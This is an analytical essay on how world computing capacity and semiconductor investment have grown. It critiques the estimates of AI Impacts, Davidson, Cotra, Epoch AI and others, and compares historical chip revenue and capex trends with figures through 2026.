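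The spending range is wide because market estimates differed. The data company Statista put world hardware spending at $418 billion for 2012 and $987 billion for 2013, apparently using different definitions. Chip revenue would have been a less uncertain input, since estimates for 2012 were within 9% of each other, but AI Impacts would then have needed the price of computation for chips alone rather than whole computers.

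### A cheaper GPU changes the answer

To rule out an estimate, AI Impacts needed the lowest available price of computation, and $3 per GFLOP/s may have been much too high. Sandberg and Bostrom had already mentioned a debate in 2008 over whether consumer GPUs cost about $0.20 per GFLOP/s.

At $0.20, Naik's lower figure would have cost about $670 billion a year, well within AI Impacts' own range for hardware spending. His upper figure would still have cost more than 80% of gross world product. The spending check therefore firmly excludes the top of Naik's range, but it excludes the bottom only if the $3 price is about right or if most of the money was spent on more expensive hardware.

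AI Impacts later added a notice that the page was out of date and "may have been inaccurate in 2015". The notice refers to unspecified new information and directs readers to a newer AI Impacts estimate, *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023). TPUs are Google's AI chips. For GPUs, the new estimate multiplies each year's market size by that year's price-performance and by the share of chips still working, assuming that chips last six years on average.

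The total for early 2023 was about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s (range 1.4 × 10²¹ to 7.8 × 10²¹), probably based on the chips' maximum speeds. Even the top of that range is below Naik's lowest figure for 2014. This supports AI Impacts' view that Naik's range was too high, although the newer count leaves out ordinary processors and many other application-specific chips.

### The apparent slowdown after 2007

AI Impacts estimated that world computing capacity grew by a factor of 1 to 7.5 after 2007. Over the nine years it counted, that is 0% to 25% a year, compared with 86% a year for application-specific computing between 1986 and 2007. AI Impacts was surprised by the difference and suggested that prices might have stopped falling so fast or that spending might have weakened.

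The lowest growth rate, 0%, is an assumption, because AI Impacts had raised its low estimate for 2015 to equal the 2007 total. The highest rate, 25% a year, depends on the GPU price used. At $0.20 per GFLOP/s, the high estimate for 2015 would be 15 times as large, and the highest possible growth rate would be about 70% a year.

A check that Grace added for 2007 also suggests a problem with prices. She used Muehlhauser and Rieber's hardware prices to value that year's capacity at about $1 trillion, or 1.5% of gross world product. That is $5 for a billion instructions per second. A fall from $5 in 2007 to $3 in 2015 would be only 6% a year, yet Muehlhauser and Rieber found that computations per dollar were still improving exponentially. The two prices are for different kinds of hardware and use different units, so at least part of the slowdown probably comes from comparing them.

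AI Impacts nevertheless used 25% as the default annual growth rate, with a high case of 86%, when it projected how many human brains the world's hardware could match. Capacity grows about ninefold in ten years at 25% and about 500-fold at 86%. The default was the top of a range for past growth, and nothing in the spending data showed that growth would continue at that rate. The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the computing capacity of AI chips alone had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

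### No measured growth rate for investment

None of these works gives a growth rate for chipmakers' capital spending or revenue. AI Impacts cites revenue growth of 5.4% a year for the computer hardware market from 2005 to 2009, but uses only the dollar amounts in its calculation.

Naik came closest to analysing investment when he studied SEMI's book-to-bill ratio, which compares new orders with completed sales. He found that when the ratio reached 1.4 or more, supply caught up with the original level of demand six to nine months later. When it was around 1.2, this took three to six months. He concluded that the industry could accommodate dramatic increases in computing capacity within a few years. MIRI reported that the industry catches up within six months.

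The data do not support an estimate as short as six months for expanding computing capacity. SEMI's ratio tracks orders for chipmaking equipment, so it shows how soon suppliers delivered more machines. Chipmakers still had to install them, often in buildings that took years to plan and build. Clearing a 40% excess of orders is also much easier than multiplying output several times over.

Naik argued in a separate 2014 essay, *Supply, demand, and technological progress*, that companies invest according to the demand they expect, so a bubble can lower costs permanently even if the demand never arrives. He cited the semiconductor investment of 1998–2001 as an example, but noted that the money might have done more good elsewhere.

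Naik doubted that demand would keep up with exponential progress, because people want improvements less once their devices are good enough. Friends he asked said they would pay $45 to $85 for a one-terabyte flash drive, at a time when $85 bought about an eighth of that capacity. The essay gives reasons investment might slow but no estimate of how fast it had grown. Its evidence comes from consumer products, but demand from AI companies later made a large difference.

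### An upper bound without a growth rate

A spending check sets an upper bound on the stock of computing capacity:

capacity ≤ highest plausible yearly spending × best price-performance × longest plausible lifetime

The upper bound on capacity holds only if the forecaster uses generous values for every input. Typical values give only an estimate, which the true figure could exceed. Even a valid bound can be far above actual capacity, because most buyers do not choose hardware for its calculations per dollar.

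The calculation also reveals little about growth. If yearly purchases grow at a rate g and hardware lasts three years, then

stock = latest year's purchases × [1 + 1/(1 + g) + 1/(1 + g)²]

The multiplier is 3.0 with no growth, 2.4 at 25% growth and 1.8 at 86%. Very different growth rates therefore imply almost the same stock, and the difference is too small to detect when spending is uncertain by a factor of five.

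The bound can show how much room spending has to grow. If hardware could take at most 10% of gross world product, or about $8 trillion in 2015, spending could have risen 5- to 27-fold from AI Impacts' figures, ignoring growth in the world economy. That would take 18 to 34 years if spending grew 10% a year, or 5 to 10 years if it grew 40% a year.

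## Investment growth rates in models of AI progress

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy drafted a forecast of when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Training is the computation in which an AI model learns from data. Cotra gave spending its own growth rate. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she multiplied three quantities: the money available for the final training run, the computation each dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use that computation.

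Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) restates Cotra's best guesses as growth rates. Spending on the largest training run and price-performance each double every 2.5 years, a continuous growth rate of about 28%. Algorithms improve at about the same pace, so the three rates add up to 84% a year. Once spending reaches 1% of US GDP, it grows only 3% a year, and the total falls to 59%. Cotra based the 1% threshold on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which she estimated at around 0.5% of GDP for four years, and she expected AI to be worth more than either.

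Cotra models spending on training runs, which differs from the chip industry's capital expenditure. A training budget pays for the use of chips for a few months, and a company can spend many times more by renting chips that already exist. Davidson cites an estimate that Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, cost about $10 million to train. That was about 0.002% of the chip industry's annual revenue, so a hundredfold increase would not have required a new fab. At 1% of US GDP, or a little over $200 billion, one training run would cost nearly two-fifths of the industry's annual revenue. The supply of chips would then matter a great deal, but none of Cotra's three quantities represents it.

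Her price-performance forecast does depend on what chipmakers invest, but part of the forecast gain comes from chips improving more slowly. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the gains she thought possible over about 20 years: a factor of 3 from better transistors, 6 from designs suited to AI, and three further factors of 2 from cheaper production and sale. Two of those last three assume slower chip improvement, which lets companies spread their research costs and sale prices over more years. The factors multiply to 144, less than the 256-fold gain from doubling every 2.5 years over that period.

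### Davidson's evidence on chip output

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to all of them. He expected investment to jump once governments and large companies recognized how much AI could earn. He argued that the supply of computation would then depend on how quickly chipmakers could expand, since buyers would pay almost anything.

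He therefore split spending on the largest training run into the world's spending on computation and the share that goes to that run. In his model, "spending" stands for the number of chips, and price-performance stands for the computing power of each chip. A rise in the price of the same chip, which extreme demand would probably cause, changes neither.

To estimate how fast the number of chips could grow, Davidson collected four kinds of evidence. All the rates are continuous.

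| Evidence | Growth per year | Source of the low and high figures | Range he took from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip industry revenue | 6–18% | 2012–2020 and 2018–2020 | 5–20% |
| TSMC revenue | 14–29% | 2011–2021 and 2019–2021 | 15–30% |
| Wartime munitions output | 20–45% | Different countries in the Second World War | 20–30% |
| Time to build a fab | 14–35% | Doubling in five years or in two | 10–25% |

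He considered industry revenue the least informative, because weak demand had held it back, and left it out of the final calculation. The midpoints of the other three ranges are 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, which average 21.7%. He rounded this to 22%.

A growth rate below 10% or above 40% would have surprised him. Growth below 10% seemed too slow for a world doing all it could to make more chips. Growth above 40% would double production in less than 21 months, which he thought very fast for a complicated process that needs specialised workers. He called the numbers in this part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and wrote that they would be better given to one significant figure than two.

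### How well the evidence holds up

Published sales do not support the 18% annual growth for 2018 to 2020, which would raise revenue by 43% over the two years. Jewell put the fall in 2019 at 12%, so revenue would have had to grow 63% in 2020, compared with 37% in the boom year 2000. The 18% also conflicts with Davidson's own 6% for the longer period. At 6% a year, the Semiconductor Industry Association's $291.6 billion for 2012 would grow to about $470 billion in 2020. If the last two years had grown at 18%, revenue in 2018 would have been about $330 billion, slightly less than the association recorded for 2014.

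The mistake does not affect the 22% figure, because Davidson had set industry revenue aside. But with the mistake corrected, none of his evidence shows the chip industry as a whole growing at close to 22% a year.

TSMC grew that fast partly by winning business from competitors, which the world's chipmakers can't all do at once. Davidson mentioned this problem and added that TSMC could hire experts from its rivals, but he expected demand after the wake-up to be much stronger than anything TSMC had seen.

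Davidson also checked whether TSMC's revenue had risen because it made more or because it charged more. Its capex was set to grow 35% a year from 2018 to 2022, which he took as a sign of real expansion. This is weak evidence, because much of the spending came too late to explain revenue in 2021. TSMC's workforce had grown only 8% a year, and Davidson doubted that output could grow 30% a year for long without faster hiring. Revenue also rises when customers move to newer manufacturing processes, which cost more per wafer and produce better chips. Davidson's model already counts better chips under price-performance, so using revenue growth to estimate growth in the number of chips counts some of the improvement twice.

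The munitions figures come from an industry that faced almost unlimited demand. Most countries' output grew 20–45% a year, and American output grew as much as 80% from a low base. Governments achieved much of this by converting factories that had made other goods. Davidson thought chipmakers could not convert other factories to make cutting-edge chips, and he chose a range near the bottom of the wartime rates.

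For fab construction, Davidson assumed that the number of fabs could double in the time it takes to build one. If building takes five years, the growth rate is ln 2 ÷ 5, or 14%, and if it takes two years, the rate is ln 2 ÷ 2, or 35%. In this simple picture, the staff of every existing fab help to set up one more. Davidson called the assumption aggressive, and the result depends heavily on it. If it took the staff of two fabs to set up a third, capacity would grow by half in each construction period, and the range would fall to 8–20%. The growth rate therefore depends on how many fabs the industry can start at once as well as on how long each takes to build.

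He also mentioned that the market for AI chips was growing roughly 30% a year, but he didn't rely on this rate because production capacity was probably shifting from other chips to AI chips.

### From 10% to 40%

A quantity with continuous growth rate g takes ln 10 ÷ g years to rise tenfold. At Davidson's central rate, chip output rises tenfold in about ten and a half years. The table's last two columns add price-performance growth, first at 25% a year, which he gives as the recent rate, and then at 88%, the highest rate he expected research to produce.

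| Growth in chip output (continuous) | Compound equivalent | Tenfold chip output | Tenfold computation, price-performance at 25% | Tenfold computation, price-performance at 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 23.0 years | 6.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 22% | 24.6% | 10.5 years | 4.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 40% | 49.2% | 5.8 years | 3.5 years | 1.8 years |

Annual chip output increases tenfold 17 years sooner if investment grows at 40% a year rather than 10%. At the higher rate, the computation that a year's output of chips can perform increases tenfold about three years sooner if chips improve at their recent pace, and only six months sooner if they improve at 88% a year. The existing stock of chips responds more slowly, as in the capital-stock formula, and Davidson's full model allows for this.

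In the model, growth continues until the world spends 10% of its annual output on computation, or roughly $10 trillion. Chip revenue was about $550 billion when the model was written, so it could grow about 18-fold before reaching that limit. That would take 13 years at 22% annual growth, 29 at 10% and 7 at 40%.

Chip output also matters less at first than the share of chips that goes to the largest training run. Davidson's central guess was that this share would grow 75% a year after the wake-up, although one passage of his report gives 110%. Adding 75% to the 22% gives 97% a year for spending on the largest run. He thought the share could reach about 10% of the world's yearly computation, for example if one project used 30% of all chips for four months. That left room for a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in 2022, but he expected this room to shrink to 10-fold to 100-fold by 2030 as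 companies scaled up.

Suppose the share can still rise 100-fold. At 75% a year this takes about six years, and chip output grows only fourfold in that time, so changing the 22% to 10% or 40% has little effect in those years. Once the share can rise no further, the growth of training budgets falls from 97% to the rate chipmakers can achieve. The first phase could be much shorter. Davidson describes one large buyer taking most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and training a model with 100 times as much computation as any before it.

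Astral Codex Ten, a blog that explained the model to a wider audience, questioned whether investors would wake up at a single moment. It considered Davidson's guess of around 2034 far too late, and suggested that the wake-up was a gradual process that had already begun and that Davidson used a single date for convenience. If so, a forecaster has to blend evidence from ordinary times and emergencies rather than switch from a historical growth rate to a wartime one in a given year. The blog also reported that most of the rapid progress near the end of Davidson's main scenario comes from software. The 22% figure is therefore important for the supply of chips but probably has little effect on his conclusion that the takeoff would last about three years.

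### Research spending and better chips

Davidson modeled the computing power of each chip using research and development spending, which he gave its own growth rate. Separating this from production spending avoids one source of double counting, but the two partly overlap in practice because better chips also need new machines.

He used a standard economic model of research, called semi-endogenous growth, in which progress depends on all the research done so far. Each time the cumulative total doubles, price-performance doubles r times:

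growth in price-performance = r × growth in cumulative research inputs

The inputs are dollars of semiconductor research spending, corrected for inflation. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives r for any period.

| Period | Growth in cumulative inputs | Growth in price-performance | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
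| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

Davidson chose the estimate of 5.2, which is based on GPUs, the chips most relevant to AI. Research became less productive after 2008 by this measure, and in his model r falls further as chips approach physical limits. The estimate attributes every improvement in price-performance to research, including any that came from larger production runs or, as in the late 1990s, from shrinking markups. Part of the high r before 2008 may therefore be due to factors other than research.

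Real research spending grew about 4% a year from 2000 to 2020. To guess how fast it could grow after the wake-up, Davidson again looked for precedents. American defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, starting from very little. Among chip companies, ASML's research budget grew 17% a year from 2016 to 2021 and Nvidia's 19%, but TSMC's only 4–5%. He settled on 17%, which gives

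17% × 5.2 = 88% a year

or a doubling of price-performance about every nine months. With the other values of r in the table, the result would range from 73% to 121%. The 17% itself is slightly uncertain even on his own terms. He describes it as a doubling every 3.5 years, but such a doubling time corresponds to 20%, which would raise the result to about 103%.

The 88% applies only once cumulative research spending is growing at 17% a year, which takes a long time. The growth rate of the total equals this year's spending divided by all spending so far. If spending has grown 4% a year for decades, the total is about 25 times the current year's spending. When annual spending starts to grow faster, it is still small compared with the total.

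The following table shows the delay in a simplified case where r is fixed at 5.2 and annual spending growth rises instantly from 4% to 17%.

| Years after the change | Growth in cumulative inputs | Growth in price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 21% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 37% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 55% |
| 15 | 13.6% | 71% |
| 20 | 15.3% | 80% |

After ten years, growth in the total is only about halfway to its new rate, which agrees with Davidson's statement that the lag exceeds ten years. Over those ten years, price-performance improves about 42-fold, compared with eightfold without the extra spending and about 6,600-fold if the 88% rate had applied from the start. Using the 88% rate without the lag would therefore cause a much larger forecasting error than choosing the wrong growth rate for chip output.

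Davidson worried that his model might overstate the delay, because it lets research spending grow faster but not jump. In the simplified case, quadrupling the annual budget at once would raise growth in the cumulative total from 4% to 16%. The semiconductor industry spent about $70 billion a year on research at the time, so quadrupling that would take another $210 billion a year and the people to use it. Doubling a year's budget probably less than doubles that year's progress, since researchers can't always work in parallel, and Davidson notes that the delay is longer when this effect is stronger.

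The size of the starting budget also depends on which research counts, which is a further difficulty. If only research on AI chips counts, past spending is small, so a surge quickly exceeds it and the lag shrinks. If materials science and electronics count too, past spending is larger and has less room to expand. Davidson thought the narrow definition suited short forecasts and the broad one suited long forecasts, so his single definition might underestimate early progress and overestimate later progress.

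### Forecasts in which fabs set the later pace

More recent forecasts put a date on the point at which AI runs out of existing production capacity. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated computing capacity for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. He measured it in H100-equivalents, which express AI computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, and projected a rise from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. That is growth of about 2.25 times a year:

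1.35 (computing power per area of chip) × 1.65 (area of AI chips produced) ≈ 2.2

Dean counts silicon rather than dollars, so changes in chip prices and profit margins cannot distort the result. But he needs to know what limits production.

He thought the supply of wafers would not limit AI chip production through 2027. AI chips had used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and some of those lines had run at only 70% of capacity. Even if AI production doubled every year, he estimated that its share would reach no more than about 40% by 2027, before counting new capacity. Four doublings from 3% give 48%, but the 15% yearly expansion he expected would bring this down to about 27%. The tighter limits were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. He expected the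 capacity for each to double every year, but increasing manufacturing difficulty to reduce that growth to a factor of 1.65 per year.

Dean expected wafer supply to slow annual growth in chip production after 2027 from a factor of 1.65 to around 1.25. A factor of 1.25 is a continuous rate of 22%, which matches Davidson's estimate. The match gives that estimate only limited support, because Dean does not derive the 1.25, and the rate is well above the 15% at which he thought TSMC was expanding. With computing power per area still growing by a factor of 1.35 a year, tenfold growth in yearly AI chip output would take 4.4 years instead of 2.9.

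*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, projected a slowdown based on what a single company could afford. From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of the largest training systems was growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year, their cost by 2.35, and price-performance by about 1.4. At this pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought impossible unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stopped growing, computing power would grow only as fast as price-performance. It would increase 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

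A commenter whose growth rates matched Dean's objected that this overstated the slowdown. He preferred to multiply computing power per area by chip production and by the share of chips in the largest training run. He thought AI had been using up spare capacity at TSMC, which could happen only once. After that, production would grow as fast as chipmakers could build fabs, which he estimated at about 1.3 times a year, while chips improved 1.2 times a year. Together these give growth of 1.56 times a year, so the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22.

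The commenter thought falling profit margins could explain part of the difference, since chips would get cheaper if production kept growing while budgets did not. Nesov replied that margins made up at most 60% of a training system's cost. Removing them would give a one-time saving of less than three years. He also saw no reason why the world's wafer supply should determine what one company could afford. His objection is sound for a single training system, but the world's total capacity does depend on wafers. Much of the disagreement also disappears if budgets keep growing slowly. If they grow 10% a year, Nesov's method gives 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54, almost the same as the commenter's rate.

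Investors may also slow down before they reach either limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that they will expand in steps and wait to see the returns from each one. Larger steps take longer. A company can buy $30 million to $1 billion worth of chips in about six months, but an investment of around $30 billion may require upgrading a fab, which takes about two years, and one of $300 billion may require new fabs, which take four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's computing capacity adds about a year of waiting, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

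Davidson and Epoch AI both use the time needed to build a fab, but they assume different amounts of growth over that time. If a fab takes 4.5 years to build, doubling in that time means continuous growth of 15% a year, and growing tenfold means 51%. A single AI company might achieve tenfold growth by outbidding others for chips, but tenfold growth worldwide would require the world's fabs to grow tenfold.

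By 2026, some analysts had shifted their attention from fabs to the EUV lithography machines inside them. In a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel predicted that these machines would become the main limit on computing capacity by 2028 or 2029. He estimated that making enough of Nvidia's next chips for one gigawatt of AI data centres would take about 2 million EUV passes, counting both processors and memory. Patel assumed that a machine completes 75 passes an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year. Making one gigawatt's worth of chips a year would therefore require roughly three and a half machines.

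Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the finished gigawatt of data centres, so money is not the immediate obstacle. ASML could make about 70 machines a year, and Patel expected little more than 100 a year by 2030, even if its suppliers expanded aggressively. The world had 250 to 300 machines and would have about 700 by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

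Patel's machine count grows 18–23% a year, close to Davidson's 22% and Dean's 25% in compound terms. It is better evidence for a rate near 20% than either of the earlier figures because it starts from an actual production limit. As Patel acknowledged, it leaves out improvements in the machines, so wafer capacity could grow faster. The 200-gigawatt figure is much less certain than the growth rate. ASML rates recent machines at two to three times Patel's 75 passes an hour, and at 150 an hour the same 700 machines would support 400 gigawatts.

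Enverus, an energy data company, forecast far lower actual production, at 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. It put AI's share of all EUV passes at 20–25% in 2025 and about 30% in 2030, and expected most of the growth to come from additional machines. Applying the 30% share to Patel's ceiling would give 60 gigawatts, so the difference in AI's share of EUV passes explains only part of the gap. Enverus considered advanced packaging the main limit in the near term, which may account for some of the rest.

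Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, adopted Patel's figure of 700 machines but assumed that half of all EUV capacity could go to AI. It projected that AI computing capacity would grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 by 2031, with annual growth slowing from 2.2 times to 1.25 times. It also calculated that the machines could produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips in total from 2026 to 2031 if all EUV capacity went to AI. At the 30% share that Enverus expected, they would produce 234 to 261 gigawatts. The forecast would then be too high, since adding the 30 gigawatts already in place would still leave the total below 370.

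Over the next few years, AI chip output may therefore depend more on how much capacity AI can still take from other products than on how fast fabs grow. Patel believed that little more could be taken from phones and PCs, but Enverus's figures imply that these and other products still used at least three-quarters of EUV capacity in 2025. If AI's share rose from 25% to 75%, its chip output would triple, about as much as it would grow in five years at 22% a year.

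Individual AI companies can similarly grow by taking a larger share of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their computing capacity faster than the world's total has grown. Within a few years they may hold so much of that total that their growth depends on overall production. Spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thought speeding up production from there would require dramatic economic changes.

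## How the historical rates compare with what followed

Chip revenue grew at close to its 2000 to 2015 rate until 2023. Capital spending had departed from its earlier trend by 2017, and in 2026 both are far above what the earlier growth rates would imply. However, much of the latest rise in revenue comes from higher memory prices, and global fab capacity has grown far more slowly than chip sales.

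### Extending the old rates to 2026

The table projects revenue and capex forward at the lowest, a middle and the highest growth rate estimated from the earlier record. Revenue starts from $335.8 billion in 2014, the last total in that series, and capex starts from $64.1 billion in 2015. All amounts are nominal.

| Series and yearly growth rate | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
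| Revenue at 3.6% (end years, from 2000) | 495 | 513 |
| Revenue at 5.5% (regression, from 2000) | 605 | 638 |
| Revenue at 7.0% (end years, from 2001) | 707 | 756 |
| **Actual revenue** | **796** | **about 1,500 (forecast)** |
| Capex at 0.2% (end years, from 2000) | 65 | 66 |
| Capex at 3.0% (regression, from 2000) | 86 | 89 |
| Capex at 4.6% (four-year averages, from 2001) | 101 | 105 |
| **Actual capex** | **166** | **about 200 (forecast)** |

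The revenue figures come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, as reported in TechNews' *全球半導體今年銷售估 1.5 兆美元創新高，AI 部署驅動* (2026). Other estimates are similar. *AI sends the semiconductor market toward US$1.6T* (Tsai, 2026) has revenue rising from $791.7 billion to $1.6 trillion. Gartner expects about $1.6 trillion in 2026, up from $809 billion in 2025, according to ITPro's *Semiconductor revenue doubles as AI data center build-outs surge*.

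Until 2023, forecasts based on the historical revenue growth rates would have been fairly accurate. Revenue of about $574 billion in 2022 was almost exactly on the 7.0% projection, and the 2023 downturn left it slightly below the 5.5% projection. Revenue then rose 51% in two years, and by 2025 it was 13% above the highest projection, a modest error after eleven years. In 2026 it is likely to be about double the highest projection.

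The capex projections failed much sooner. Even the fastest path does not reach $101 billion until 2025, but chipmakers were already spending that much in 2019. Capex grew about 10% a year from 2015 to 2025, while revenue grew about 8% a year from 2014. Before 2015, capex had grown more slowly than revenue, so a forecaster who expected that to continue would have been wrong about which would grow faster.

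A forecaster would have erred most by extrapolating equipment sales, which shrank 2.0% a year from 2007 to 2015. At that rate, they would have been about $30 billion in 2025. *Global semiconductor equipment sales set to hit record US$165.9B in 2026* (Hess, 2026) reports a mid-2026 SEMI forecast which implies that they were about $135 billion.

The error ranges did better than the central forecasts, but only the widest one included actual 2025 capex of $166 billion. The regression's one-standard-deviation range was $55 billion to $123 billion. The random walk's range, $16 billion to about $270 billion, was too wide to be much help in planning.

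### Surges in 2017 and 2021, and a mild fall in 2023

IC Insights recorded a 41% jump in capex in 2017, to about $94 billion. A year earlier, weak demand for DRAM had led Samsung and SK Hynix to cut their spending by 13% and 14%, according to I-Connect007's *Eleven Companies Forecast to Account for 78% of Semi Capex in 2017*. Later figures from IC Insights imply that capex remained above its 2017 level, at about $102 billion in 2019 and $113 billion in 2020, although the firm had forecast a slump for 2020.

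The next surge followed the pandemic, when demand for electronics recovered faster than supply. Most fabs ran at well over 90% of capacity and many foundries at 100%, and capex rose 36% in 2021. IC Insights expected another 24% rise in 2022, then lowered its forecast to 21% in *Semi Capex On Pace For 21% Growth to $185.5B This Year*. Jewell later put the 2022 rise at 15%.

By 2023 chipmakers had too much capacity again. The January edition of Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024) estimated that in 2023 fabs used only 69% of their capacity, DRAM revenue fell 38.5%, and capex fell 10.2%. The July edition reduced the estimated fall in capex by almost half, to 5.6%, so the size of the downturn was still uncertain after the year had ended. Both estimates are far smaller than the 41% fall in 2009.

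For the latest years, van Gerven (2026), in *Semiconductor capex to jump 20 percent in 2026*, cites estimates from Semiconductor Intelligence, a consulting firm.

| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Compiler |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 64 | Gartner |
| 2017 | about 94 | IC Insights |
| 2019 | about 102 | IC Insights |
| 2020 | about 113 | IC Insights |
| 2021 | 154 | IC Insights |
| 2022 | 182 | Gartner |
| 2023 | 172 | Gartner |
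| 2024 | 155 | Semiconductor Intelligence |
| 2025 | 166 | Semiconductor Intelligence |
| 2026 | 200 (April forecast) | Semiconductor Intelligence |

Several of these amounts are calculated from the sources' growth rates. The apparent drop in 2024 may not be real, because the data switch to a different source at that point and Gartner expected a 2.4% rise that year, to $176.4 billion. If Gartner's 2024 figure was right and spending then grew by the 7% that Semiconductor Intelligence reported, capex grew about 11% a year from 2015 to 2025 instead of 10%.

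### Memory prices account for most of the 2026 jump

ITPro reports that Gartner expects memory revenue to reach $837 billion in 2026, almost four times the 2025 total of about $220 billion. Gartner expects revenue from all other chips to grow 21.9%, from $589 billion to $718 billion. Memory therefore accounts for about 83% of the expected increase in chip revenue.

Gartner expects memory revenue to rise by about a fifth from 2026 to 2027, but memory output cannot grow nearly as fast. SEMI projects that fabs using 300-millimetre wafers will have capacity for 4.1 million memory wafers a month in 2026 and 4.2 million in 2027, a rise of 2.4%.

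Wafer counts understate growth in output because newer processes fit more bits on each wafer. But DataCenterNews points out that these processes are also more complex, and that moving production lines to them limits the growth of effective capacity. DQIndia's *Memory industry to maintain cautious capEx in 2026* reports that the research firm TrendForce expected memory makers' 2026 investment to have only a limited effect on the supply of bits.

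If memory makers ship 25% more bits in 2026, the average price of a bit would have to triple to produce Gartner's revenue figure. At unchanged prices, the extra bits would bring total chip revenue to about $990 billion, a rise of 23% instead of 92%. The 25% is an assumption, but no plausible growth in output would explain most of the increase in revenue.

Consumer memory prices roughly quadrupled between September and November 2025, according to Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*. The research firm Omdia expected phone makers to ship about as many smartphones in 2026 as in 2025 but to spend more on chips because of higher memory prices (Semicon Leaders Asia's *Omdia Raises 2026 Semiconductor Revenue Forecast on Surging Memory Demand*). In both cases, chip revenue rises faster than the number of chips.

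Treating the 92% as growth in real chip spending would therefore greatly overstate the growth of computing capacity. The extra revenue may still affect capacity later, since it gives memory makers money to build fabs.

### How professional forecasters did

In July 2024, Gartner predicted that capex would grow until 2026, when the market would have "another memory-driven correction". The prediction fitted the usual boom-and-bust cycle, but memory makers led an increase instead. Van Gerven reported in April 2026 that memory makers would account for 45% of the year's capex, and that Micron and SK Hynix each planned to spend over 40% more than in 2025.

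Later figures are consistent with this. Micron raised its capex plan for fiscal 2026 from $18 billion to more than $27 billion, according to 中财网's *AI驱动全球半导体资本开支进入军备竞赛* (2026). In October, SEMI expected spending on equipment for 300-millimetre fabs to rise 31% in 2026, to $149 billion (박, *AI 대호황에 반도체 장비투자 쑥…올해 1490억달러*, 2026).

Gartner's forecasts for 2025 were much better. In January 2024 it expected capex to grow 6.6% in 2025, and Semiconductor Intelligence later reported growth of 7%. Gartner's July forecast implied 2025 revenue of about $737 billion, and its later revenue figure was 10% higher. The forecasts were useful over about a year of fairly normal growth but failed at the turning point, when chipmakers would have needed them most.

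Forecasts made much closer to 2026 missed too. At a SEMI seminar in May 2025, a speaker projected that capex would rise as a share of chip revenue because advanced chips need more investment (3D InCites' *Takeaways from the SEMI Capex and Capacity Seminar*). By April 2026, Semiconductor Intelligence expected the share to fall to 19%. With revenue of $1.5 trillion, capex of $200 billion would be 13%, close to the lowest yearly ratio since 1980, and capex of $230 billion would be 15%. Advanced chips may well need more investment per wafer, as the speaker expected, but the ratio fell because revenue grew so fast.

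Deloitte cited a December 2025 industry forecast of $975 billion for chip revenue in 2026 and expected about $200 billion of it to come from memory. Gartner's later figures are about $580 billion higher in total and $637 billion higher for memory. The underestimate was therefore entirely in memory, and the earlier forecast was slightly too high for other chips.

In late 2025, TrendForce expected memory makers to be cautious in 2026, raising capex by about 14% for DRAM and 5% for flash memory. Within months, the two memory makers in van Gerven's article were planning increases of over 40%.

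### Wafers, revenue and computation grow at different rates

SEMI (2025) projects that capacity for 300-millimetre wafers will grow 7% a year from the end of 2024 through 2028, reaching 11.1 million wafers a month. Over the same period, it expects capacity for advanced processes, which it defines as 7 nanometres and below, to grow about 14% a year, from 850,000 wafers a month to 1.4 million. It expects advanced capacity to grow 18% in 2026, to 1.16 million wafers a month, and about 10% a year after that.

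AI computing capacity is growing much faster than semiconductor investment did historically. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

| Measure | Yearly growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer capacity, 300-millimetre fabs | 7% (2024–2028, projected) | 10 years |
| Advanced wafer capacity | 14% (2024–2028, projected) | 5 years |
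| Chip revenue | 22% (2025) | 3.5 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 150% (since 2024) | 9 months |

All four rates are for yearly production or sales, not for the accumulated stock of chips. The stock of AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

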